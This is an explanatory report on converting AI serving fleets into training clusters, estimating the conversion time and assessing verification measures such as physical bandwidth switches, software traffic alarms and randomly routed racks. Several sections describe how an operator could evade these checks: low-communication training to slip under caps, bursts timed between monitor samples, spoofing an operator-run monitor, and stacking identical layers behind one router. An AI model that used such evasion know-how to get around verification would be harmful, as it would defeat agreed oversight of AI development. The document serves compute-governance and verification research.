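# Converting an AI serving fleet into a training cluster: how long it takes and who could notice

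## How a serving fleet differs from a training cluster

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). During training, thousands of accelerators process an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Serving, or inference, uses the finished model to answer users' requests without changing its parameters. A serving fleet is a group of accelerators used to answer these requests, while a training cluster is a group connected by a network fast enough for thousands of them to update one model together.

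A serving fleet and a training cluster can use identical chips, which makes it harder for a government to halt the training of larger models while people go on using the existing ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways for one country to check on another. One they found promising was to restrict the network between small groups of chips, so that the chips could serve models but not train large ones together. The value of such a restriction depends on how quickly an operator could undo it. Conversion time is the time from the decision to convert a serving fleet until a large training run is working on it. The detection window, in which a check could reveal the violation early enough to matter, is the conversion time plus the part of the training run during which stopping it would still deny the violator something.

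### Gradients and tokens

The largest models do not fit on one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes. The H100 GPUs that Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each, so even a server with eight of them is too small. One working copy of the model therefore needs sixteen or more chips, which constantly exchange partial results during both serving and training.

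Serving and training differ in how copies of the model interact. To answer a request, a serving copy first reads the prompt (prefill) and then generates its answer one token at a time (decode). A token is a word or a fragment of one. Neither stage depends on any other copy. A fleet with 128 copies therefore works like 128 separate machines that share one entry point for requests, and in the simplest arrangement only text goes in or out of each.

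A training copy also begins by reading text and predicting each next token. It then makes a backward pass to compute the gradient, which describes how a slight change in each parameter would change the error. For much of Llama's training, Meta ran 128 copies side by side, each on 128 GPUs and each reading different text. After every batch, the system had to average all 128 sets of gradients, an operation called all-reduce, and apply the same update to every copy. Without the averaging, the copies would drift apart into 128 different models, each trained on a small fraction of the text. Shainer's NVIDIA article *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes how delay or scarce bandwidth during operations like all-reduce stalls the whole run.

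Scher and Thiergart put numbers on the difference. They treat each 128-GPU copy as a pod, a small group of accelerators with fast links among themselves, and calculate how much data has to cross the pod's boundary. There is one gradient per parameter, at 16 bits, which they put at 812 GB per training step. A step takes 6.2 seconds. (Meta's published figures give the same answer: a batch of 16.8 million tokens, the usual six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and 16,384 GPUs each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second.) So each pod must send, and also receive,

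812 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s.

For serving, they start from a measured rate of about 5,000 prompt tokens a second on 16 GPUs, which scales to 40,000 a second on 128. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 KB/s.

Generated text needs less bandwidth than prompts, about 17 KB/s, because decoding is slower. Gradient traffic is about 1.5 million times the prompt traffic. Even during training, the text needs only about 45 KB/s per pod.

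That ratio depends on several simplifications, which bias it in different directions. The training estimate is low because Meta averaged its gradients at 32 bits, which doubles the traffic, and because Scher and Thiergart have each pod exchange its gradients once with a hypothetical central server, while the usual all-reduce methods move more data. The serving estimate of 85 KB/s is high in one respect, since compression could shrink a token to less than one bit. But it may be far too low overall, because serving has since become much faster and because the estimate scales a 16-GPU measurement up to 128 GPUs, which Scher and Thiergart acknowledge is a major source of error.

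In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) repeated the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, about thirty times the Llama rate. A serving group of 72 GPUs then needs about 1.4 MB/s, while training with a ten-second step needs about 134 GB/s in each direction, so the ratio drops to roughly 100,000. They also measured traffic on two small servers with four GPUs in total and found about 1 GB/s sustained in training and 10 KB/s in serving. The ratio is again about 100,000, though four GPUs are weak evidence about a production fleet.

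The gap of five orders of magnitude between training and serving traffic leaves a lot of room for error in the inputs, but a different kind of work could close it. The calculation covers training in which every copy holds the full model, updates all of its parameters and synchronizes at every step. Some training methods exchange gradients far less often or in compressed form. An operator could also split one model by layers across pods, so that only intermediate results pass between them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training split this way still needs at least a thousand times the traffic of serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add two exceptions that they leave unresolved. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its graded attempts at tasks, consists largely of inference, and LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights. On their small cluster, generating one image every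 two seconds produced peaks of about 700 KB/s, well above text generation and well below training.

### The layers of a cluster

The smallest unit is the chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and has 80 GB of fast memory. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has up to 288 GB, according to NVIDIA, its designer. A server combines several accelerators, such as GPUs, with ordinary processors (CPUs) that feed them data. Meta's Llama servers each had eight GPUs and two CPUs. The equivalent unit in NVIDIA's current design is a tray with four GPUs and two CPUs.

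Racks have changed more than servers. Each of Meta's training racks held two servers with a total of 16 GPUs. According to NVIDIA, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs on 18 trays, plus nine switch trays, and weighs about as much as a pickup truck.

The switch trays belong to the scale-up network, the very fast links inside a server, rack or pod. On the H100 servers this network, called NVLink, stopped at the edge of the server. On an NVL72 rack it runs through some 5,000 copper cables in the rack's spine and gives every GPU 3.6 terabytes per second, counting both directions, to the other 71. Software can treat the rack as one large accelerator. NVIDIA plans a version that joins eight racks, 576 GPUs, in one scale-up network, which would stretch the idea of a small pod considerably. (The word is slippery already. Meta gives the name pod to 3,072 GPUs, and NVIDIA to a 40-rack system with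 1,152.)

Data leaves the scale-up network through network cards. NVIDIA builds these into the compute tray, so a rack comes with them even if the buyer doesn't plan to train models. They provide 1.6 terabits per second (200 GB/s) per GPU, about a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth in each direction.

The training network, also called the back-end or scale-out network, lies beyond the cards and joins many pods. It is usually a Clos network, a layered arrangement of switches that gives every machine many paths to every other. In the one Meta used for Llama, a switch in each rack served 16 GPUs. A middle layer connected 192 racks at full speed, and a top layer connected eight of those blocks into a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. Meta deliberately gave the top layer only a seventh of the capacity that full speed would have required.

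Most links between racks run over optical fiber. An optical transceiver plugged in at each end converts electrical signals to light and back, though NVIDIA's newest switches have this function built in. Some data centers route their fibers through a patch panel, a board of sockets where a technician or a robot can rearrange links, or through an optical circuit switch, which redirects light between fibers under software control without anyone moving a cable.

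Meta's engineers could use a top network layer with limited bandwidth because they matched the work to the wiring. The chips that exchange the most data sat in the same server, successive layers of the model ran across servers, and the gradient exchange, which tolerates delay best, used the longest paths. Spread over 128 GPUs, the average of 131 GB/s comes to about 8 gigabits per second each, on links that ran at 400. Even if the true figure is four times higher, to allow for 32-bit gradients and an all-reduce that moves more data, it stays under a tenth of the link speed. An operator in a hurry could therefore use much less bandwidth than the original network had, provided the exchange overlaps with computation instead of waiting for the end of each step.

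Training needs storage for the text it reads and for checkpoints, the saved states from which a run resumes after a fault. Meta's storage held 240 petabytes on 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 terabytes per second, but checkpoint writes still saturated it for short periods. Large installations often give storage its own network. *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, an NVIDIA reference design, specifies NVLink inside each of eight racks, InfiniBand (a fast alternative to Ethernet) between the racks, and a separate InfiniBand network that feeds in training data from storage.

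### What serving now needs as well

A few years ago, one could have said that serving a model happened within a single server, while training it spanned many. Serving the largest models now uses most of the layers just described, for two reasons.

Some models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialized sub-networks, called experts. An efficient service spreads the experts over many chips and sends tokens among them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this on eight-GPU servers, using 32 GPUs (four servers) for each prefill unit and 144 GPUs (eighteen servers) for each decode unit. Traffic between the servers in a unit has to go through their network cards, so a fleet of this kind needs a fast back-end network even if it is used only for serving.

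The other reason is the separation of prefill from decode. Prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory speed, so operators run them on different machines. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this the standard architecture for large-scale serving. When prefill finishes, the machine must send the decode machine its cache, a record of the whole prompt in the model's internal form that is far larger than the text itself. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, one eight-GPU group running the model MiniMax-M2.5 produced cache data at about 60 gigabits per second. At that rate, 128 GPUs would produce 120 gigabytes per second, almost exactly the same as the gradient traffic in the Llama example.

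| Traffic leaving a group of 128 GPUs | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, training Llama 3.1 405B | 131 GB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| Caches, MiniMax-M2.5 | 120 GB/s | scaled from *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Caches, Ring-2.5-1T | 5 GB/s | scaled from *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Generated text, Llama 3.1 405B | 17 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart |

The models and chips differ from row to row, so the rows can be compared only by order of magnitude. Ring-2.5-1T belongs to a newer family of hybrid models whose caches grow much more slowly with prompt length, yet its traffic is still about 300,000 times that of generated text. The gap between serving and training therefore depends on how requests are divided among pods. It holds if each pod handles whole requests. If prefill and decode run in separate pods, a monitor looking only at volume could mistake ordinary serving for training, and a limit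 tight enough to stop training would also stop the service.

A rack-scale machine can hold both the prefill and decode stages, so the cache traffic between them doesn't have to leave the rack. *ISER-MoE* (2026) served DeepSeek-V4-Pro this way on a single 72-GPU rack of NVIDIA's GB300 generation. Its four configurations used 40 to 56 GPUs, with 16 or 32 for decode and the rest for prefill, and handled 388 to 2,626 requests at once. This was one experiment on one model, though the model is large and current.

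Storage complicates this a little. Conversations with AI agents repeatedly reuse the same long prompts, so operators keep caches for later use. The Vera Rubin platform includes a tier of flash storage for these caches, which racks share over fast Ethernet. An operator confined to single racks would have to give up that sharing or fit it within the limit.

### What an operator has to change

Conversion can involve four kinds of change. The most visible is to network hardware: cards, switches, transceivers and fiber. The topology, or pattern of connections, may need to change even if all the hardware is on hand, because a network designed to link a few racks for serving may have too little capacity between distant racks.

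Software changes in every case. The operator must stop the serving programs, configure the switches, and start a scheduler and a training program that can divide the model over this particular network. The training program must also survive breakdowns. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama's training, about one every three hours, and 35 of them came from network switches and cables. The run still spent over 90 percent of its time on useful work because automated tools handled nearly all of the restarts. A team without such tools could connect every cable and still have no working training run, so its conversion would be unfinished by the definition above. The fourth thing is storage, which must hold the training text and save checkpoints quickly.

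The time available to detect a conversion depends as much on the length of the training run as on the length of the conversion itself. If a fleet converts in a week and then trains for two months, observers have less than ten weeks to catch it, and most of that time comes after the technicians have left the data center floor.

How many of the four items an operator must deal with depends on the fleet's starting state. Many large fleets already have a training network. In October 2025 Microsoft's Azure cloud opened a cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs. Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* describes it as purpose-built for OpenAI's inference, yet InfiniBand connects all of its racks, and Microsoft advertises clusters of the same design for training models "in weeks instead of months". This is largely deliberate. Microsoft's *From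 Wisconsin to Atlanta* refers to "fungibility across the AI lifecycle", meaning that the same machines should be able to do any stage of the work. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the network at Fairwater, the company's newest type of data center, connects every GPU to every other. An operator converting such a fleet still has to deal with software and data.

A fleet's network can also be throttled or unplugged, though the switches and fiber may still be in the building. Either a bandwidth limiter, which is a device or setting that caps how much data can enter or leave a pod per second, restricts traffic between pods, or a technician has disconnected the cables between them. Proposed agreements aim for this condition, with caps as low as a megabit per second, but so far it exists only in proposals and small prototypes. A network tap, which copies or measures the traffic on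 a cable for a monitor, might accompany the limiter. To convert such a fleet, the operator has to remove or bypass the restriction, in front of a camera in some designs.

Other fleets may never have had a training network. Their racks have scale-up links and network cards, and an ordinary data-center network carries requests and answers. The operator must obtain and install switches, transceivers and fiber, then test thousands of links before any large training run can start.

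The hardest fleet to convert is one whose chips cannot join a large network at all. Kulp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that manufacturers could produce chips in a "fixed set", tightly linked to a few partners and incapable of fast connection to anything else. Scher and Thiergart drew on that proposal for their idea of limiting existing networks, which suits chips already in use. Their version is easy to reverse, which is convenient if the parties later agree to allow training but also makes it easier for one of them to cheat. A fixed set has no larger network to restore, so the operator has to replace the chips or find a way to train across very slow links.

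## A serving fleet that already has a training network

A serving fleet that already has a training network can be converted with software alone, and several companies convert part of theirs every day to save money. Demand for answers follows users' waking hours, so an operator that buys enough accelerators for the busiest hour has idle ones for much of the day, while its researchers wait for machines. These companies lend the idle machines to research and take them back before the next peak. Engineers have published how long this small-scale conversion takes.

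### Lending machines between serving and training

Around 2020 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, ran separate clusters for serving and training. In one serving cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, the share in use fell to 42 percent before dawn and rose to 95 percent at the nightly peak. Meanwhile, training jobs waited more than 3,000 seconds on average for machines. A scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which machine, and *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) described one that lends whole servers from the serving cluster to the training cluster. A revised version followed in *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

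The servers stay where they are. Each cluster has a whitelist of the servers it controls. Lyra lends a server by adding it to the training cluster's list and takes it back by stopping the jobs running there and removing it from the list. Every five minutes, it decides whether to lend or take back servers, using a forecast of demand for the next five minutes. It always holds back 2 percent of the serving cluster, and it lends only within one data center, where bandwidth between servers is consistently high.

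Lyra tested this on eight servers with 64 GPUs, half of them for serving. Over eight hours, 180 training jobs were submitted, and the scheduler lent serving GPUs to training six times and took GPUs back eight times. Whenever it interrupted a training job, it had to save the job's state, stop it, restart it on different servers and load the state, which took 63 seconds on average. Lyra also simulated 15 days of work on 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 serving GPUs. In the simulation, the average wait fell from 3,072 to 2,010 seconds, the average time to finish a job fell by about a third, and the share of all GPUs in use rose from 52 to 65 percent.

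So a scheduler can hand over a server in about a minute, but the jobs were small. The experiment on real machines excluded any job that needed more than 16 GPUs. Its serving chips were also much weaker than its training chips, so the three servers on loan at the busiest moment equaled one training server. No job in this work required thousands of borrowed GPUs to update one model together.

More recent disclosures come from fleets with better chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account from early 2025 of using every node to serve users during the day and moving some nodes to research and training at night. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the fleet's daily cost as $87,072 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, which works out to a modest average of about 1,800 GPUs serving users.

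The largest published example is Alibaba's internal cloud. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) analyzes six months of its records, covering 155,410 GPUs and 81 departments. A department there can put a serving task on standby for a rebate. The system then diverts the task's requests and replaces its main process with one that does nothing. This frees the GPUs but keeps the task's container (its packaged software environment) in place so the task can resume quickly. Low-priority jobs use the GPUs in the meantime. When the serving task needs them back, a low-priority job has 60 seconds to save its work and exit, and takes 13 seconds on average. With these low-priority jobs, the share of GPUs allocated rose from 68 to 93 percent.

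Most of the borrowers, however, ran batch inference rather than training, for example to generate data or evaluate models, while 94 percent of training jobs ran at high priority on guaranteed machines. Training needs long, stable allocations, which idle capacity that disappears every morning doesn't provide. The largest generative AI job in the records used just over 2,000 GPUs, but the records leave out the training of the biggest foundation models, which typically happens on dedicated clusters. For similar reasons, *Recycling the World Computer*, by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin, recommends using the cloud company Modal's idle GPUs, which are scattered over many regions, mainly for fault-tolerant tasks whose copies exchange little or no data.

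Runway, which makes video-generation models, moves machines more slowly. It runs separate clusters for research and for its public service. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026) report in *Borrowing the Night* that draining a node in one cluster, tearing it down and rebuilding it in the other takes 20 to 60 minutes. A single shared cluster would avoid most of this delay, but the company keeps two so that a runaway research job can't take down the public service, and so that researchers can try new drivers and network software without risk to customers. Because transfers are slow, the company plans them in five fixed time windows a week.

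It is hard to establish how common shared fleets are. Microsoft builds its machines for either use, but CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company that sells a single cluster for both, says most AI organizations keep separate pools. Cisco, which also has a product to sell, describes cloud providers that run two separate networks. A serving pool beside a training cluster may therefore have no connection to the training network, so its operator would also have to lay cables.

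### The steps and their duration

A violator would want to move thousands of machines and keep them for months, whereas lending moves a few at a time. Suppose the fleet has 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 servers, as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

The operator first drains user traffic by sending no new requests to these machines and letting requests in progress finish, which should take minutes. Long conversations and agents' tasks consist of many separate requests, so other machines can handle the later ones. An operator willing to let some requests fail can skip the wait.

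If one scheduler controls both serving and training, the operator can reassign machines by changing a list. If the clusters are separate, the machines must be rebuilt. Rebuilds can run in parallel, so 2,048 servers need not take much longer than one, although some rebuilds will fail and need attention. Alibaba's engineers found that free GPUs are often scattered across access switches. Each switch serves 256 to 512 GPUs, and communication is fastest among GPUs on the same switch. They found room for eight 128-GPU jobs on A100 chips if a job could spread across switches, but for none if it had to stay on one. The free GPUs are scattered because other jobs occupy the machines in between, so an operator that clears the whole fleet avoids the problem. The penalty for spreading out is also mild. Keeping a job on one switch raised all-reduce bandwidth by 27 percent, but Llama's gradients needed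 less than a tenth of what its links could carry.

The operator can then distribute the training software as a container, but must divide the model among the chips in a new way because training takes more memory. A serving copy needs only the parameters. A training copy also holds the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which in a common setup brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 6.5 terabytes, or the memory of more than 80 H100s, whereas about 16 can serve the model.

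Reinforcement learning has made switching between inference and training routine, because it alternates between generating attempts and learning from them. In *TIDE* (2026), each GPU holds an inference program and a training program and runs one at a time. In one configuration, eight GPUs each run their own copy of the model for inference, but training uses four copies on two GPUs each, so a GPU that finishes inference early may have to wait for its partner. Another method spreads the training state over many GPUs. Training can begin once enough of them are free to hold that state, and the rest can join one at a time. An operator could use the same approach to start a forbidden run on a few hundred GPUs while the others were still serving users.

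A laboratory that trains its own models already has training software that works at this scale. A company that only serves other people's models would have to adapt public training software to its own network, which could plausibly take weeks. This would be the slowest step of the conversion, but the company could do it in advance on a small, legal cluster.

Before the first training step, every GPU has to find the others and open channels to them, which is slow if implemented carelessly. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that this setup first took ByteDance 1,047 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, and under 5 seconds after its engineers removed unnecessary waiting. On more than 10,000 GPUs it took under 30 seconds. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that at Meta the standard library needed over four minutes on 96,000 GPUs, and that the company's own version is up to eleven times faster.

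A channel may be open but slow, and a single slow link holds back every GPU that waits for it. The operator therefore has to run all-reduce tests on small groups of servers, then on larger ones, and compare the speeds. If a group is slow, the operator has to find the faulty server, transceiver or cable, and sometimes a technician has to replace a part. The tests can run on all groups at once and take hours. Repair time depends on how many faults turn up, but the operator can start training without the faulty servers.

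Reading the training text puts little load on storage. At the 45 KB/s per pod that Scher and Thiergart's figures imply, 128 pods would read about 27 terabytes in 54 days, which a single 100-gigabit link could deliver in about 36 minutes. Checkpoints need faster storage. One for Llama would take up roughly 5 terabytes, which Meta's storage could write in a few seconds at its full 2 TB/s. Storage with a hundredth of that speed would need about four minutes, which is acceptable if training continues during the write. A serving fleet with very little shared storage might need new machines to hold checkpoints, so the conversion would involve hardware as well as software.

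The right-hand column of the table contains estimates for a 16,384-GPU fleet. No operator has published a timed conversion of this size.

| Step | Documented duration | Estimate for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Drain user traffic | 13 s on average to evict a low-priority job (Li, Yang and colleagues) | Minutes to an hour |
| Reassign machines | 20–60 min per node between clusters (Dorsey and Kafonek) | Minutes with one scheduler, up to half a day with two |
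| Install and start training software | 63 s to move a small job (Li, Xu and colleagues) | An hour if it is ready, weeks if it is not |
| Open communication channels | Under 30 s on 10,000+ GPUs (*MegaScale*) | Under a minute to several minutes |
| Test links, exclude or repair bad nodes | None | Half a day to three days |
| Connect data and checkpoint storage | None | An hour, or days if storage is short |
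| Scale up to the full run | None | Hours to a day |

Many of these steps can overlap. A laboratory that trains models regularly could probably have a large run working one to three days after deciding to convert its fleet, depending mainly on how long link testing takes. If its machines already alternate between serving and training, a day may be enough.

### Failures in the first weeks

Even after a training run starts, hardware faults may stop it every hour. These faults are less noticeable during serving, because a failed server takes down only the copy of the model it helps run. In ordinary synchronized training, the same failure halts all 16,384 GPUs until the system removes the server and reloads a checkpoint.

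The more GPUs a job uses, the more often it fails. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that on two of Meta's clusters, jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. It projects 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for 131,072. These projections are rough. Scaling the 1,024-GPU figure in proportion to the number of GPUs would give half an hour at 16,384, while the Llama run of that size, on a different cluster, averaged about three hours between interruptions.

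How much training time failures waste depends on how fast the operator can restart. If failures come every 1.8 hours, as projected, and engineers take an hour to restart the run by hand from hourly checkpoints, each failure destroys half an hour of work on average, and the fleet spends only about 46 percent of its time on useful training. With automatic restarts in five minutes and a checkpoint every ten, the figure is 91 percent. On 100,000 GPUs or more, even the four minutes that Meta's engineers needed to open channels would take up over a fifth of the time, so they worked on reducing it.

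The failure rate is likely to be higher than these averages early in a run, because short tests usually miss intermittent faults. If a faulty server stops training once a week on average, a one-hour test has a 0.6 percent chance of exposing it and a one-day test a 13 percent chance. If 40 of the 2,048 servers had such faults (an assumed share of about 2 percent), they would add almost six interruptions a day to the thirteen that the projection implies. If the operator removed each one when it first failed, about 15 would remain after a week and 5 after two weeks. A fleet that starts training within days may therefore need several weeks to run steadily.

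A serving fleet has some advantage here over a new cluster such as xAI's Colossus, which took 19 days from first rack to training. The serving fleet's chips have been running for months, so most of those prone to early failure have already failed. The links between racks may have carried little traffic, but switches and cables caused fewer than a tenth of the interruptions in the Llama run. If the fleet already lends machines to training every night, that training will have exposed many of the bad links too.

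These early failures make the training run longer but hardly delay its start. They give anyone trying to catch a violation another week or two to recognize the training itself, but no extra time to spot the preparations.

### Slower answers for users

Outside observers have little preparation to detect, because the conversion needs no deliveries or new cabling and the building looks the same from above. The pattern of its power draw may change once training starts. The other outward sign is that the converted machines stop serving users.

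Whether users notice depends on how close the service already runs to its limit. Dorsey and Kafonek explain this with queueing theory, in which the expected wait grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. At 80 percent utilization, the factor is 5. If the operator removes a tenth of its machines, utilization rises to 89 percent and the factor to 9. If it removes a fifth, requests arrive as fast as the remaining machines can answer them, and the queue grows without limit. At night, with half the demand, the same loss would go unnoticed. An operator that had given up too much capacity would therefore have to accept delays or ration its service during the busiest hours, when the change would be easiest to notice.

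Large companies could hide the loss of serving capacity more easily. They can shift users to another data center, move some to a smaller model, or rent replacement servers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI startups that have committed to more servers than they now want. A violator in that position could take back servers it had rented out without affecting its own service.

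Companies also ration access for innocent reasons, and they do so often. *Google Limits Meta's Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) reports that Google restricted Meta's use of its models because capacity was short. In August 2026 OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap that it had dropped earlier in the summer, which annoyed customers quoted in *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (The AI Downside, 2026). *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would make such limits more common. An outsider who treated every limit as a sign of conversion would often raise false alarms. A sudden, lasting drop in one company's capacity would justify asking the company about it, but little more.

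The company's own records would be better evidence on that question. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every GPU-hour by type of work and publish the shares that go to research and to customers. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of this scheme, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error for a company with 300,000 accelerators could be as large as about 18,000 accelerators, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

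## Serving racks held apart by bandwidth limits

Dean and Larsen's audit relies on a company's records of what its chips did, whereas a bandwidth limit on the network between pods would restrict what the chips can do. To convert a fleet with such a limit, an operator would also have to undo it. How long that takes depends on how the limit is implemented, and the published designs range from a hand-operated switch to a program on the operator's own servers.

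### A switch that inspectors can see

Scher and Thiergart's design keeps full-speed links among the 128 GPUs of a pod and puts a device with a physical switch at the pod's boundary. In one position the device passes about 1 megabit per second, and in the other 400 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-center link. Inspectors can check the switch's position in person or through a security camera without learning anything about the operator's models, code or data. They would also have to monitor the supply of the devices and cables, because an operator could tamper with either to carry more data than it should. Scher and Thiergart expect that the device could be ready in under two years, mostly by adapting existing technology. Unplugging cables would work in the meantime.

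The low setting is far below anything an operator would choose, since even a standard Ethernet cable carries at least 1 Gb/s. To arrive at it, Scher and Thiergart estimated how little traffic a determined violator might need. They began with the 131 GB/s per pod of Llama's training and applied two savings from research on distributed training, which tries to train one model across poorly connected sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains alone for many steps and only then shares the accumulated changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, it performed about as well as ordinary training on a model of 150 million parameters. On a model of 1.1 billion, it did slightly worse with 125 steps. Scher and Thiergart concluded that pods could probably exchange data 100 times less often. A separate compression method shrank the gradients 117-fold without harming the result. Counting each saving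 as a factor of 100 gives

131 GB/s ÷ 100 ÷ 100 ≈ 13.1 MB/s.

A cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) is about a hundredth of the bandwidth that even this low-bandwidth run needs, so it would slow the run roughly 100-fold. The cap still leaves room for the 85 KB/s of prompts that a serving pod reads. The weakest step in the estimate is multiplying the two savings together. The compression result came from fine-tuning, which is brief further training of a finished model, and the savings may not fully multiply. Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment rough and offer the cap only as an illustration.

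### An alarm in software

The prototype that Sarbakysh and Moskvin published in July 2026 is much simpler. They used two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s (an older NVIDIA GPU), joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server reads the network counters every 15 seconds and sends them to a database, which raises an alarm if traffic between the servers exceeds 1 MB/s or reaches 2 GB in an hour. In the full procedure, the verifier (the party that checks compliance) supplies the program and agrees on a threshold with the operator. The operator installs the program and vouches that it covers every link, and the verifier reads the results on a dashboard or in periodic reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that deployment takes "a couple person weeks" of engineering work.

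Ordinary training of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, thousands of times the alarm's threshold. A later run used DiLoCo to try to evade the alarm, exchanging weight changes only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s that set off the alarm. Traffic from serving text, images and short videos stayed under 1 MB/s once the model had loaded.

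An operator could time short bursts to fall between samples, and only the hourly total would catch them. The hourly total is also the stricter threshold for steady traffic, because 2 GB in an hour averages less than 0.6 MB/s. Neither threshold stops a training run, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

The program's serious weakness is that it runs on the operator's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls every step from measurement to report. It also watches only the channels their experiments used, but a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the management network.

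Moving the limiter onto separate hardware would help. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that uses data processing units (DPUs) to limit bandwidth at each server tray. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a DPU as a programmable network processor that takes over work from a server's main processor. A DPU has its own processor cores and memory, so a verifier could in principle control the limiter without controlling the server.

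On current NVIDIA hardware, however, a DPU handles only part of the traffic. Each tray has four adapters for the training network and one DPU, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, and the parts list in NVIDIA's *Appendix B* assigns the DPU to management and storage traffic. A limiter on the DPU would leave the training adapters unrestricted, so technicians would have to unplug those as well. Unplugging only the training adapters would not isolate the rack either, because its 18 DPUs, at 400 Gb/s each, could together carry 900 GB/s, almost seven times the gradient traffic of a Llama pod. The switches behind them may not be able to carry that much between all racks at once, but an agreement that ignored this second network would leave a large loophole.

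### Racks behind a random router

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* has the most elaborate design. Each pod is one rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200-generation GPUs, which can serve a model with about 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A limiter on the rack's outside connection caps traffic at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

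A router between users and racks sends each request to a randomly chosen rack. Racks can receive data only through this router, not directly from each other. This is meant to stop an operator from splitting a large model by layers across racks, since each rack would have to send its results to a rack that holds the next layers. With at least 100 racks behind each router, a message reaches its intended rack at most once in a hundred tries on average, and the failed attempts use up the other racks' bandwidth.

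Lucid Computing points out that an operator who decides which racks sit behind which router can get around this by loading the same layers onto every rack behind one router, because any random choice is then correct. The company therefore wants auditors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically. After a reshuffle, a violator would need 30 to 70 hours per rack to move its training data back into position through the capped connection.

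Random routing makes serving less efficient too. A user's second message usually reaches a different rack from the first, which has no cache of the conversation and must process it all again. An AI agent's web searches and code would have to run outside the rack, with the results returning as new requests. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for model developers, but thinks modest re-engineering would be enough. The company had not built the design when it published it, and it used Claude to generate the calculations behind the cap.

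### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Scher and Thiergart's cap for a pod is 125 kilobytes per second, while Lucid Computing's is 125 megabytes per second. Both calculations start from the number of tokens a pod can read, and most of the difference comes from what each adds to that.

| Step in setting the cap | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second, whole pod | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
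| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Allowance for encryption, formatting and retries | None | 3× | 3 |
| Allowance for images | None | About 11× | 11 |
| Margin above the heaviest expected traffic | 1.5× | 2.1× | 1.4 |
| Cap | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s | 1,000 |

Images widen the gap as much as faster chips do. Lucid Computing calculates that incoming data would reach at most 5 to 6 MB/s for text alone, but could reach 60 MB/s for image-heavy requests. Scher and Thiergart accept that their cap might rule out generating images and video. They suggest limiting most pods to text and running a few under closer supervision. An agreement for text-only racks could therefore set a cap at about a tenth of Lucid Computing's without slowing the service.

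The two caps also have different purposes. Scher and Thiergart wanted theirs to hold back a run the size of Llama's even if the violator used very efficient methods. Lucid Computing set its cap according to what serving needs, and also relies on the router and each rack's limited memory to hinder the training of a model ten times larger than those the racks serve. Such a model's training state would fill the memory of 36 to 71 racks, and the company estimates that the restrictions would slow the run at least 350-fold.

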